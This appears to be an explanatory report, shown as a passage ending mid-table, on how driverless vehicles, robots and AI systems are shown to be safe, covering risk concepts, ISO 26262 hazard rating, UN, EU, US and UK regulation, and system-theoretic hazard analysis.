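# How an AI or robotic system is shown to be safe: laws, standards, testing, audit and independent review

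## What it means to establish that a system is safe

Safety assurance means showing that a machine or piece of software is safe enough to use, and giving other people good grounds to believe it. Engineers have done this for lifts, aircraft and factory presses for generations. Driverless vehicles, robots and AI models now need it too, but they are harder to assure because much of their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written instructions. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems.

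Nobody can observe safety directly, because even a fairly dangerous vehicle gets through most days without hitting anyone. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 100 driverless delivery vehicles that together cover 5 million km a year and hit a pedestrian once every four years on average. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−m), where m is the average number per year. That chance is 78% for this fleet (m = 0.25) and 37% for a fleet four times as dangerous (m = 1). A year without a collision is therefore only about twice as likely for the safer fleet, and this evidence arrives after the vehicles are already on the street.

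Anyone who wants to know more, or to know it sooner, has to infer it from tests, analysis of the design, the way the maker works and the record of similar vehicles. The engineers hold most of the evidence, an assessor or an authority sees part of it, and the pedestrian in the district sees none, so somebody has to pass the conclusion on. The UK government notes that the organisation providing the assurance is as important to the public as the process. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders do not regard a developer's internal audits as credible or independent, however useful the developer finds them. Outside assessors complain that firms hold back information, some for commercial reasons and others because they do not know what an assessor needs and fear giving away too much.

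### Hazard, risk and unreasonable risk

A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. International standards bodies use "harm" to cover injury to people and damage to property or the environment (ISO/IEC Guide 51). Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pedestrian to show how a hazard leads to harm. A collision is possible wherever vehicles and people share a street, but the danger arises only when a vehicle does something dangerous, such as failing to slow down, while a person is near. Even then, harm follows only if nothing prevents the collision. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the vehicle behaves dangerously, how much of the time it is somewhere that behaviour could hurt someone, and how often someone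 or something can still prevent the collision.

This example uses invented numbers for the delivery fleet. The vehicles brake too late once every 100,000 km, which makes 50 late stops a year. A pedestrian is in front of the vehicle in one of every 20 late stops, or 2.5 times a year. An emergency brake or the pedestrian's own quick step prevents a collision in nine out of ten of those cases, which leaves 0.25 collisions a year, or one every four years. The 40 km/h limit makes each collision less severe, so it lowers the risk even if the number of collisions stays the same.

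The one-in-20 figure in the multiplication is questionable because it depends on late braking being unrelated to who is in the road. If the vehicle brakes late because its cameras fail to recognise certain pedestrians, a pedestrian will be in front of it in far more than one in 20 cases of late braking.

Engineers accept that some risk will remain. ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles' electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. This definition sets no specific threshold. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can hand the driving back to a person, and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles both treat risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a vehicle with a competent and careful human driver. The delivery fleet would be compared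 with careful people driving vans on the same rounds.

The public may well take "safe" to mean being in no danger at all, as it does in dictionary definitions that Nolte and colleagues cite. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety arguments for automated vehicles, recommends stating the remaining risk openly so that nobody expects "zero risk". That seems right, since a single injury would disprove a promise of zero risk. A maker can't eliminate risk through overly cautious driving either. A delivery van that stops at every uncertainty makes few deliveries, and it may stop in front of a fire engine. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) recounts that emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody definitively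 traced an injury to these incidents, and many involved no dangerous movement by the vehicle.

Koopman and Widen also point out that car makers usually check that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, but ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. A vehicle with 40 hazards, each posing a tolerable risk alone, could pose an intolerable risk in total. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

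### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that meeting those requirements makes the system safe in real use.

A system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe, because the requirements themselves can be wrong. The developers of one driving automation system programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles (9 km) an hour, which traffic law forbids, and a safety recall followed. An engineer who tested the car against its requirements would have found nothing wrong, because the requirements allowed a rolling stop. Finding the defect required comparing the requirements with the law, or with what other people at a junction expect.

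The problem extends beyond one company. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen observe that this implicitly assumes a vehicle will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers some of the remaining hazards, those caused by incomplete requirements and by the technical limits of sensors and software.

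Both kinds of check apply only to the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, places, weather and speeds. These conditions are called its operational design domain. Evidence that the delivery vehicles are safe at 40 km/h in their own district is not evidence that they are safe on a motorway.

### Who contributes what

NIST, the US standards agency, sorts those who check products into four groups in its *Conformity Assessment Basics*: the maker, the customer, an independent third party and the government. Academics, campaign groups and other outsiders whom nobody hired form a fifth group that now checks AI and driverless vehicles.

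A law specifies what someone must show, to whom and when. Legislators write it and an authority enforces it. A standard turns the law's broad aim into definitions and procedures that a maker can follow. Standards are drafted by expert committees on which industry is well represented. A test records how the system behaves in chosen conditions. Makers run most tests, though customers and paid laboratories run some.

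The maker also writes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. In an audit, someone compares the maker's processes, records or product with set criteria. The auditor may be a colleague, a customer or a paid third party. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor. An independent review begins from questions that the maker did not choose. Some reviewers are public accident investigators and others are unpaid outsiders. The outsiders can examine only what they have access to, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to AI models and in what form.

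Laws, standards, testing, audit and independent review cannot replace one another. A system can pass every test even if the tests were poorly chosen, and an audit of a company's procedures may not examine the system itself. Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps*, a report on the regulation of automated driving, that technical measures alone cannot reduce the risk of such systems to a tolerable level, and that management and regulation are also needed.

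The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, follow that logic. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, use test environments that meet credibility criteria, and monitor performance after release. It must also have an audited safety management system, which sets out the processes and responsibilities for controlling safety throughout a product's life. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

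### Why the usual methods fit learned systems badly

For a conventional machine such as a hydraulic press, engineers can write down what each part must do, list how it can fail and trace what each failure would cause. This method depends on knowing how the machine behaves when nothing is broken, and engineers do not fully know that about a learned system.

Burton and McDermid divide the resulting uncertainty into three kinds. Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour would be in every reasonably foreseeable situation. Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform, for instance when rain degrades a sensor or when the software reacts differently to two nearly identical scenes. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the safety argument has valid evidence and sound reasoning, and whether it will still hold over time. Each kind can increase the others.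 For example, testers can't be sure that they have covered what the vehicle should do if nobody has been able to specify it.

Nobody can write a rule that picks out every pedestrian and nothing else. The rule would have to cover a person in a wheelchair, a child in a carnival costume and a man behind the mattress he is carrying. Developers therefore train a model on labelled images, which serve in place of a written requirement. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify.

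The gap also appears in decisions that look simple. In one case Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit the person too. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. Pulling over after a crash is a sensible requirement, but it lacked the condition that the car first locate the injured person. The company portrayed the event as a freak accident that no one could have foreseen, but any human driver would have known to check where the pedestrian was before moving.

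A system cannot be fully verified without a full specification to check it against. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, warned that some learned vision components may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. Inspecting the model does not solve this problem either. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, describe models with up to trillions of interacting parameters, in which a slight change of input can change the output significantly. For example, a vehicle may recognise a cyclist in one video frame and miss the same cyclist in the next.

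Unlike a factory press behind a guard, a driverless vehicle works in an open environment and must handle whatever it encounters. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the robotaxi company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had driven into closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Closed lanes and police officers are not unusual, and rarer conditions are harder to anticipate. ISO 21448 asks developers to keep searching for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour until the unknown ones that remain are sufficiently improbable. But Burton and McDermid object that the standard offers no guidance on how to set a number for "sufficiently", and some unknown conditions will always remain.

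The vehicle must also keep itself within its operating conditions, much as a pilot decides not to take off into a storm. If fog settles on the delivery district, or a diversion leads out of it, the vehicle has to detect this and respond safely, unless someone has assigned that job to another system or person.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to machine learning. Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped engineering plan that pairs each requirement with a check. Nolte, Salem and colleagues reply that the open environment also breaks it, whatever technology the vehicle uses. They have a good point, because a program of hand-written rules would also have an incomplete list of the police officer's gestures. Machine learning does make the model opaque and sensitive to small changes, and it requires developers to show that the training data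 were adequate. Both sides agree that rigorous engineering used to give strong grounds for expecting a system to be safe, which testing then confirmed or refuted, and that this has been lost. Where those grounds are weak, the case for safety depends more on test results, and the delivery fleet's year without incident is only weak evidence.

**Software that changes after release.** The car industry usually considers a vehicle safe once it enters series production, and treats a defect found later as a lapse in development or manufacture. Driverless vehicles receive new software throughout their lives, partly because nobody can foresee every situation and the maker has to correct problems found on the road. Each correction creates a new system to assess, and may not fix the problem. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating whether Waymo's 2025 software recall had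 stopped its robotaxis from passing stopped school buses (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and reports indicated that the violations had continued after the update (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

Retraining makes this worse than an ordinary software fix does, because it can change many parameters at once and so alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, change in the same way and have no fixed use. Suppose the operator of the delivery fleet installs new software every six weeks. Each version then drives about 580,000 km before the next one replaces it. At a rate of one pedestrian collision per 20 million km, that is about 3% of the distance in which one collision would be expected. The record of earlier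 versions is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the maker can show the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

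## Finding the laws that apply and the proof they demand

The maker of the delivery fleet has to find out which laws apply before it can plan its tests, because laws differ in what a maker must prove, to whom and when. Which laws apply depends on what the machine is, where it will run and what its software does. In the EU, a van that drives itself on public roads falls under vehicle law, a robot arm that loads the van at the depot falls under machinery law, and a program that ranks applicants for depot jobs falls under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One company could easily have to comply with all three.

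### Approval, self-certification and general duties

In the EU, Britain and Japan, a new vehicle design needs type approval, which means that the maker must get an authority to approve the design before anyone may sell vehicles built to it. Countries that apply the same UN vehicle regulation accept one another's approvals. This saves a lot of repeated testing, but it also means that pedestrians in one country depend on how thorough an authority in another country was. In January 2026, when the UN working party on automated vehicles reviewed its new rules, Switzerland's representative asked whether certain powers of approval authorities also belonged to authorities that only receive an approval. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, Britain's representative answered that only the authority granting the approval has them.

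The United States relies on self-certification for vehicles. The maker declares that its vehicle meets every federal safety standard that applies, and can sell it without prior government approval. NHTSA enforces the standards afterwards by testing vehicles already on sale and investigating defects. This works well when a standard sets a measurable limit. For example, the main test in the federal brake standard for cars requires a stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The maker and NHTSA can each run this test and should get the same result.

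EU law sets general safety duties for machinery, lifts and toys, listing essential requirements in broad terms. The maker assesses the risks, reduces them, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. Some categories need a check by an outside body before sale. For the rest, an authority might not open the file until someone complains or gets hurt. The maker has to prove that it looked for the hazards and dealt with them properly, which is harder to check than a stopping distance. Consumer products without a law of their own fall under the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires them to be safe and leaves the maker to work out most of the details.

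### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two parallel sets of rules, because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement based on mutual recognition of type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without type approval, chiefly the United States. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, the last of which is a category that could suit small delivery vehicles.

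Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. If more than one fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and takes effect when the six months end, in late January 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quoted the working party's secretary as expecting January 2027, which fits the formal notice. Even after adoption, the regulation will not bind a country that objected or gave notice that it would not start applying it.

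Global Technical Regulation 26 does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement should begin the process of adopting it, and a party that decides it cannot adopt the rules sends the forum a written explanation. Countries may also go further than the UN text. China's representative told the working party that China was basing its own regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

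Some of the requirements concern the driving itself. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, identifies three: the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", the system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving, and if it cannot avoid a collision, it must aim to make it less severe. The draft sets no numerical performance thresholds and prescribes no technology. Most of it covers how the maker must support its claim to meet these requirements.

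The company must run a safety management system, which concerns how the company operates more than the vehicle itself. Internal and external auditors must examine the system periodically. For the delivery fleet, an auditor might ask who can approve a software update, who can stop one, and how a report of late braking gets from a depot to the engineers.

The maker must also write a safety case for the vehicle's automated features. It must describe the operating conditions, including the light and the other road users the vehicle will meet. A maker that leaves snow out of the description has less to prove about driving in snow, as long as the vehicle responds safely when snow starts to fall.

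The maker also has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible enough to support the conclusions drawn from it. For example, if a simulator gives wet cobblestones the same grip as dry asphalt, successful emergency stops in it are not evidence that the vehicle can brake safely in the rain. Authorities therefore assess the test environments as well as the results, and they can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

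Once the vehicles are in use, the maker must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report to the authorities. In its comments to NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) described a reporting scheme made up of prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The maker must also use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis.

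Finally, each vehicle needs a data recorder for automated driving. The maker must protect the data against tampering and make them retrievable through an electronic interface in a standard format. It must also supply the information needed to interpret them, so that investigators don't have to rely on the maker's engineers to read the data.

Assessors will probably have to start work before they have agreed guidance on all this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the guidance is still a draft. The forum may adopt it at its March 2027 session, some weeks after Regulation 185 could take effect. Some countries wanted to finish it sooner, while others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The rules are also likely to change. GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments that the European Commission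 proposed in October 2026 for a second phase, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once.

### Vehicle law in the EU, the United States and Britain

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows type approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route between fixed points, and valet parking. The delivery fleet would qualify under the first because it stays in its own district.

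The vehicle's maker would submit a description of the system and its operating conditions, an account of the tests, the results and their uncertainty, and a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, would then assess the vehicle against the regulation's requirements. These include more numerical requirements than the UN text, but few of them concern the probability of hitting a person. A vehicle that has to stop because of a fault should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². One that carries standing passengers should normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s². The vehicle must record 17 kinds of event, including detected collisions and the start of emergency manoeuvres, each with the time, position and software version.

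The regulation leaves much more to the maker in deciding how safe the vehicle must be overall. The maker sets the boundaries of the operating conditions and defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where they exist, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. Even with type approval, the operator may still need permission to run the fleet from the country or city where it wants to deliver, because member states keep the right to regulate traffic and local transport services.

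The EU also limits the number of driverless vehicles by approving them under a small-series scheme, which exempts them from certain other vehicle rules as long as no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type are registered in the EU each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with valet parking. It limits self-parking cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. The tests place an object in spots such as behind a curve, near the bottom of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

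In the United States, no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. The maker certifies the brakes, lights and airbags as it would for any other car, and a vehicle that meets the existing standards needs no federal approval to drive itself. NHTSA can act against an unreasonable risk to safety, mainly by investigating vehicles already on the road. State rules vary. The United States supported the UN rules, but Sidley considers it almost certain that it will not turn them into federal regulation. The UN rules would also be hard to reconcile with federal law, which requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A maker cannot certify that a car "shall not cause a collision" in the way it certifies that the car can stop within 70 metres.

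Recent federal rulemaking has dealt mostly with standards that assume a human driver. A rule about what the driver must be able to see or reach, for example, makes little sense in a van with no driver's seat. NHTSA examined 81 standards to determine how they could apply to such designs, and in September 2025 the Department of Transportation announced changes to the standards on gear selection, windscreen clearing and lights. Those changes would help a maker certify a van without a steering wheel, but would not require it to show that the van drives safely. NHTSA came closer to the question of proof in January 2026, when it requested comments on the UN draft and said the answers could affect future domestic action. In February, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the state-by-state rules with a federal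 framework.

Consumer Reports warned NHTSA against simply adding a safety case to self-certification. If nobody outside the company reviews the document, the maker alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough, and the safety case becomes a paperwork exercise. The organisation asked for an independent assessment, by NHTSA or by outside experts, and for objective criteria in place of a bare comparison to a careful human driver. The warning is fair, because self-certification does not require an official to read the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale, as type approval does.

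Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised in addition to getting type approval. The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and circumstances it is meant for. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Ministers must set out the safety standard in a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also requires a named company to be responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in the vehicle to take over. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the full regime working in the second half of 2027.

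### Robots and high-risk AI

The robot arm at the depot comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027. The regulation covers machines and their safety components. It excludes road vehicles that need type approval but covers machinery mounted on them, such as a crane on the back of a driverless lorry. The maker has to assess the risks, meet the essential health and safety requirements and keep the technical file. If the arm uses a self-evolving, machine-learning system for a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes near, a notified body has to assess that system.

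An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control, or because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs third-party assessment under EU product law. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system and monitor the AI system after release. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

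The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties for listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the first original deadline, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

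The new dates also affect which systems are covered, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. A maker that lawfully sells even one unit before the deadline can go on selling the same model afterwards without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. That gives it a reason to launch early and to describe later software updates as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

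The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that sends a lift to the busiest floor would not qualify, but software that decides whether the doors can close still could, because its failure could injure someone.

The amendment went further for machinery, removing it from the AI Act's direct requirements because legislators wanted to spare makers two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with a consistent level of protection, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Driverless vehicles were already in a similar position, since most of the AI Act applies to them only through vehicle law.

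This leaves about a year and a half in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the new AI requirements, though the general duties still hold. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Once standards under the AI Act exist, makers can also follow those and be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

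### Who decides what the words mean

Suppose a cyclist swerves around an opening car door and into the path of a delivery van, which brakes at once but still hits the bicycle. The van's maker could argue that the cyclist caused the collision. The cyclist could answer that a careful driver would have passed the parked cars more slowly. The assessor has to decide who is right, because the words "shall not cause a collision" do not settle it.

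In May 2026 the engineers' association SAE proposed a procedure for such cases in *ADS* (2026). A maker would have to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the system during its road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the system had played a part, the maker would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. Collisions after release would be handled through in-service monitoring, taking local law into account. The assessor would have a definite explanation to examine, but would still have to decide whether it was good enough.

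Even the strict rule for valet parking depends on this kind of judgement. The car must avoid all collisions in its path, but the maker specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in the tests, meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the maker chooses an object the size of a standing child, the basic tests will not show how the car responds to a toddler crawling behind a pillar. The authority can ask for additional tests, but someone there has to recognise the need for them.

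Nolte and colleagues write that legislators can make such laws more concrete by giving makers metrics and checklists, or by defining "safety" and "risk" more precisely. Metrics make decisions more predictable, but they can lead people to focus on the wrong things. When the EU drafted its 2022 rules, the European Transport Safety Council objected that the tests concentrated on how automated vehicles deal with other vehicles and did too little to cover pedestrians and cyclists, even though the rules would allow driving in cities.

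Much of the regulators' case for rules based on outcomes is that a fixed list of tests covers only the situations its writers thought of, and developers can tune a system to pass it. The European Commission says it requires documentation from the maker as well as tests because automated driving systems are so complex. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes the UN approach as a move from prescriptive rules to a more flexible model. That flexibility also made it possible for countries with type approval and countries with self-certification to share a common text. The argument against a fixed list is convincing, but without one, much more depends on the assessor's competence.

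### Uncertainty on public roads

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave. The 2022 regulation limits where they may drive, requires tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of inspections of how its parts work, and relies on road tests and surveillance after release. Eriksson says this removes the boundary between testing and use, so the public become subjects in an experiment that lasts as long as the vehicles are on the road. Throughout, regulators and makers keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

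Regulators would probably accept much of this description. They require monitoring because approval cannot settle everything. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, likewise welcomes the UN rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology. The dispute is over whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough and who bears it.

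If a maker registered 1,500 of the delivery vans in a year, the EU's small-series limit, and each drove 50,000 km annually, they would cover 75 million km a year. At one pedestrian collision per 20 million km, they would have about four collisions a year. A design four times as dangerous would cause about 15, and the authority would soon notice the difference, but only after pedestrians who never agreed to take part had been injured. Eriksson's criticism therefore applies most strongly to regulators who wait for collisions, and less to those who start with few vehicles and act on near misses.

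The table shows the position in December 2026.

| System | Law | Proof demanded | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle, EU | Regulation 2022/1426, amended 2026 | Tests, documentation and a safety management system showing no unreasonable risk | Type-approval authority |
| Driverless vehicle, countries applying the UN rules | UN Regulation 185, from the end of January 2027 unless too many parties object | Safety case, audited safety management, credible tests, monitoring and a data recorder | Type-approval authority |
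| Driverless vehicle, United States | Federal safety standards and state rules | Certification to existing standards, none of which covers driving ability | Maker, with NHTSA enforcing afterwards |
| Driverless vehicle, Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not yet fully in operation | Ability to drive itself safely and legally | Secretary of State for Transport |
| Robot or other machine, EU | Machinery Regulation from January 2027, with AI requirements by August 2028 | Risk assessment and technical file | Maker, plus a notified body for some learned safety functions |
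| AI for a listed use, such as recruitment, EU | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, logging, oversight and accuracy | Usually the maker |
| AI safety component in a lift or medical device, EU | AI Act and product law, from 2 August 2028 | The same AI requirements, within the product's conformity assessment | Maker or notified body, depending on the product law |

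## Identifying hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable

The maker of the delivery fleet has to turn "no unreasonable risk" into something its engineers can design for. It states the operating conditions, lists and rates the hazards, and writes safety requirements to address them. It also sets an acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. Engineers usually repeat these steps several times, because if they can't meet a requirement at 40 km/h, they may have to go back and lower the speed.

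### Stating the operating conditions

The maker might say that the vehicle will drive on the streets of one district, at up to 40 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Each of these conditions adds hazards. Driving at night means meeting pedestrians in dark clothes, and driving past a primary school means meeting children who run. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by a consultant at the firm, contrasts a shuttle that runs round a business park in fine weather and daylight with a robotaxi meant to drive on British roads at any hour, and the two need fundamentally different work to show that they are safe.

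The essay warns that if developers alone choose the operating conditions, they may pick ones that are profitable or easy. They may also play down the system's limits when selling it and stress them after a crash. The essay argues that regulators should help set the conditions, for instance by requiring every system to handle the vulnerable road users common in its area. It also argues that the conditions should cover hostile acts such as jamming satellite navigation.

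The description also has to fit the roads as they are. CIHT, the British professional body for highways and transportation, points out that driverless vehicles will meet worn lane markings, badly signed roadworks and places where old and new markings are both visible.

A limit helps only if the van can detect when it has crossed that limit, and Koopman and Widen consider this even harder than stopping safely afterwards. If the training data contained too few people in yellow, the software might not recognise a road worker in a yellow jacket as a person, and it would have no sign that it had missed anyone.

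### Rating a hazard

To list hazards, engineers can take each function of the van and ask what would happen if it were absent, late, too weak or unwanted. Late braking could hit a pedestrian, and braking for no reason could cause a cyclist to hit the back of the van. The list covers only situations that somebody thought of. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, a situation its designers had made no provision for.

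Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van while a delivery vehicle approaches at 40 km/h, and a fault keeps the vehicle from braking. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate this event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3, and a collision that could well kill someone gets S3. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in the situation. Delivery vehicles pass parked vans on every round, so this event gets E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the people involved could avoid the harm. An event gets C2 if at least 90% of drivers could avoid it, and C3 if fewer could.

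The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard sets out the levels in a table, but when every rating is at least 1, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. For a lower total, ordinary quality management is enough.

| How the engineers describe the event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
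|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver is on board and could usually avoid the harm | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Nobody is on board | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Nobody is on board, and only the moments when someone steps out count as exposure | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |

Controllability ratings assume a driver, but the delivery vehicle has nobody on board. A remote operator would see the pedestrian too late, and a pedestrian with a second's warning may not jump back in time. Engineers therefore give the vehicle the worst controllability rating. Koopman and Widen call using controllability for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic". An automatic emergency brake does not improve the rating, because engineers rate the vehicle as if it had no safety mechanisms. The brake is one way to meet the requirements that follow from the rating.

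The last row of the table shows how the description of a situation can change the level. If someone steps out in front of a vehicle about once a month, counting only those moments lowers exposure to E3 and the level to C. The standard forbids describing situations so narrowly that the level becomes inappropriately low, but an assessor still has to notice when a maker has done this.

The engineers use the rating to write a safety requirement, for example that the vehicle must still be able to brake after any single electrical fault. The level determines how strictly they must design, check and test the parts involved. Level D also sets a target that random hardware failures should defeat the requirement less than once per 100 million hours of operation. If the fleet averages 20 km/h, it drives 250,000 hours a year and should have such a failure less than once in 400 years.

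### Hazards when nothing is broken

The fleet brakes late 50 times a year, or once every 5,000 hours. That is 20,000 times the rate the hardware target allows, so broken parts can account for very few of the late stops. Most must come from equipment that works as its designers intended but still misjudges the scene. In one of Koopman and Widen's cases, a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked only the front half, although it had also detected the rear half, and drove into the rear.

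Methods designed for component failures do little against errors in recognising objects. A second computer protects the vehicle if the first breaks down, but not if both run the same model and misclassify a pedestrian's head, just visible above a bonnet, as part of a parked van. Adding a radar might help, because it is likely to make different mistakes from a camera.

A vehicle can also perceive everything correctly and still hit someone because its requirements are wrong. At 40 km/h it covers 11.1 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², its stopping distance is

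vt + v²/2a = 5.6 m + 8.8 m = 14.4 m.

If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the vehicle hits them at about 21 km/h. If it were travelling at 30 km/h, it would stop in 9.1 metres, before reaching them. The engineers could therefore require the vehicle to slow to 30 km/h beside parked vans, as a careful driver might.

The new requirement would not protect everyone. To stop for a pedestrian who steps out three metres ahead, the vehicle would have to pass every parked van no faster than 14 km/h. The maker has to decide which pedestrians to plan for, which is partly a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

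### Control, feedback and remote staff

A driverless fleet also depends on remote operators, technicians and a mobile network. An accident can happen even when the people follow their instructions and the network works as specified. Analysts can look for such accidents using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, in which they examine who controls what, and with what information.

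The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and the conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure. In the delivery fleet, the remote operator instructs the driving software, the software controls the brakes and steering, and images and status messages travel back. The analysts then identify the circumstances in which each instruction would be unsafe. The table lists these circumstances for the operator's permission to drive round an obstruction.

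| Type of unsafe instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No operator answers, and the vehicle goes on blocking a fire station |
| Given when it should not be | The operator gives permission while a pedestrian stands in front of a lorry, out of the camera's view |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The permission arrives four seconds after the image it was based on, and someone has since stepped out |
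| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The permission remains valid after the vehicle has stopped again for something else |

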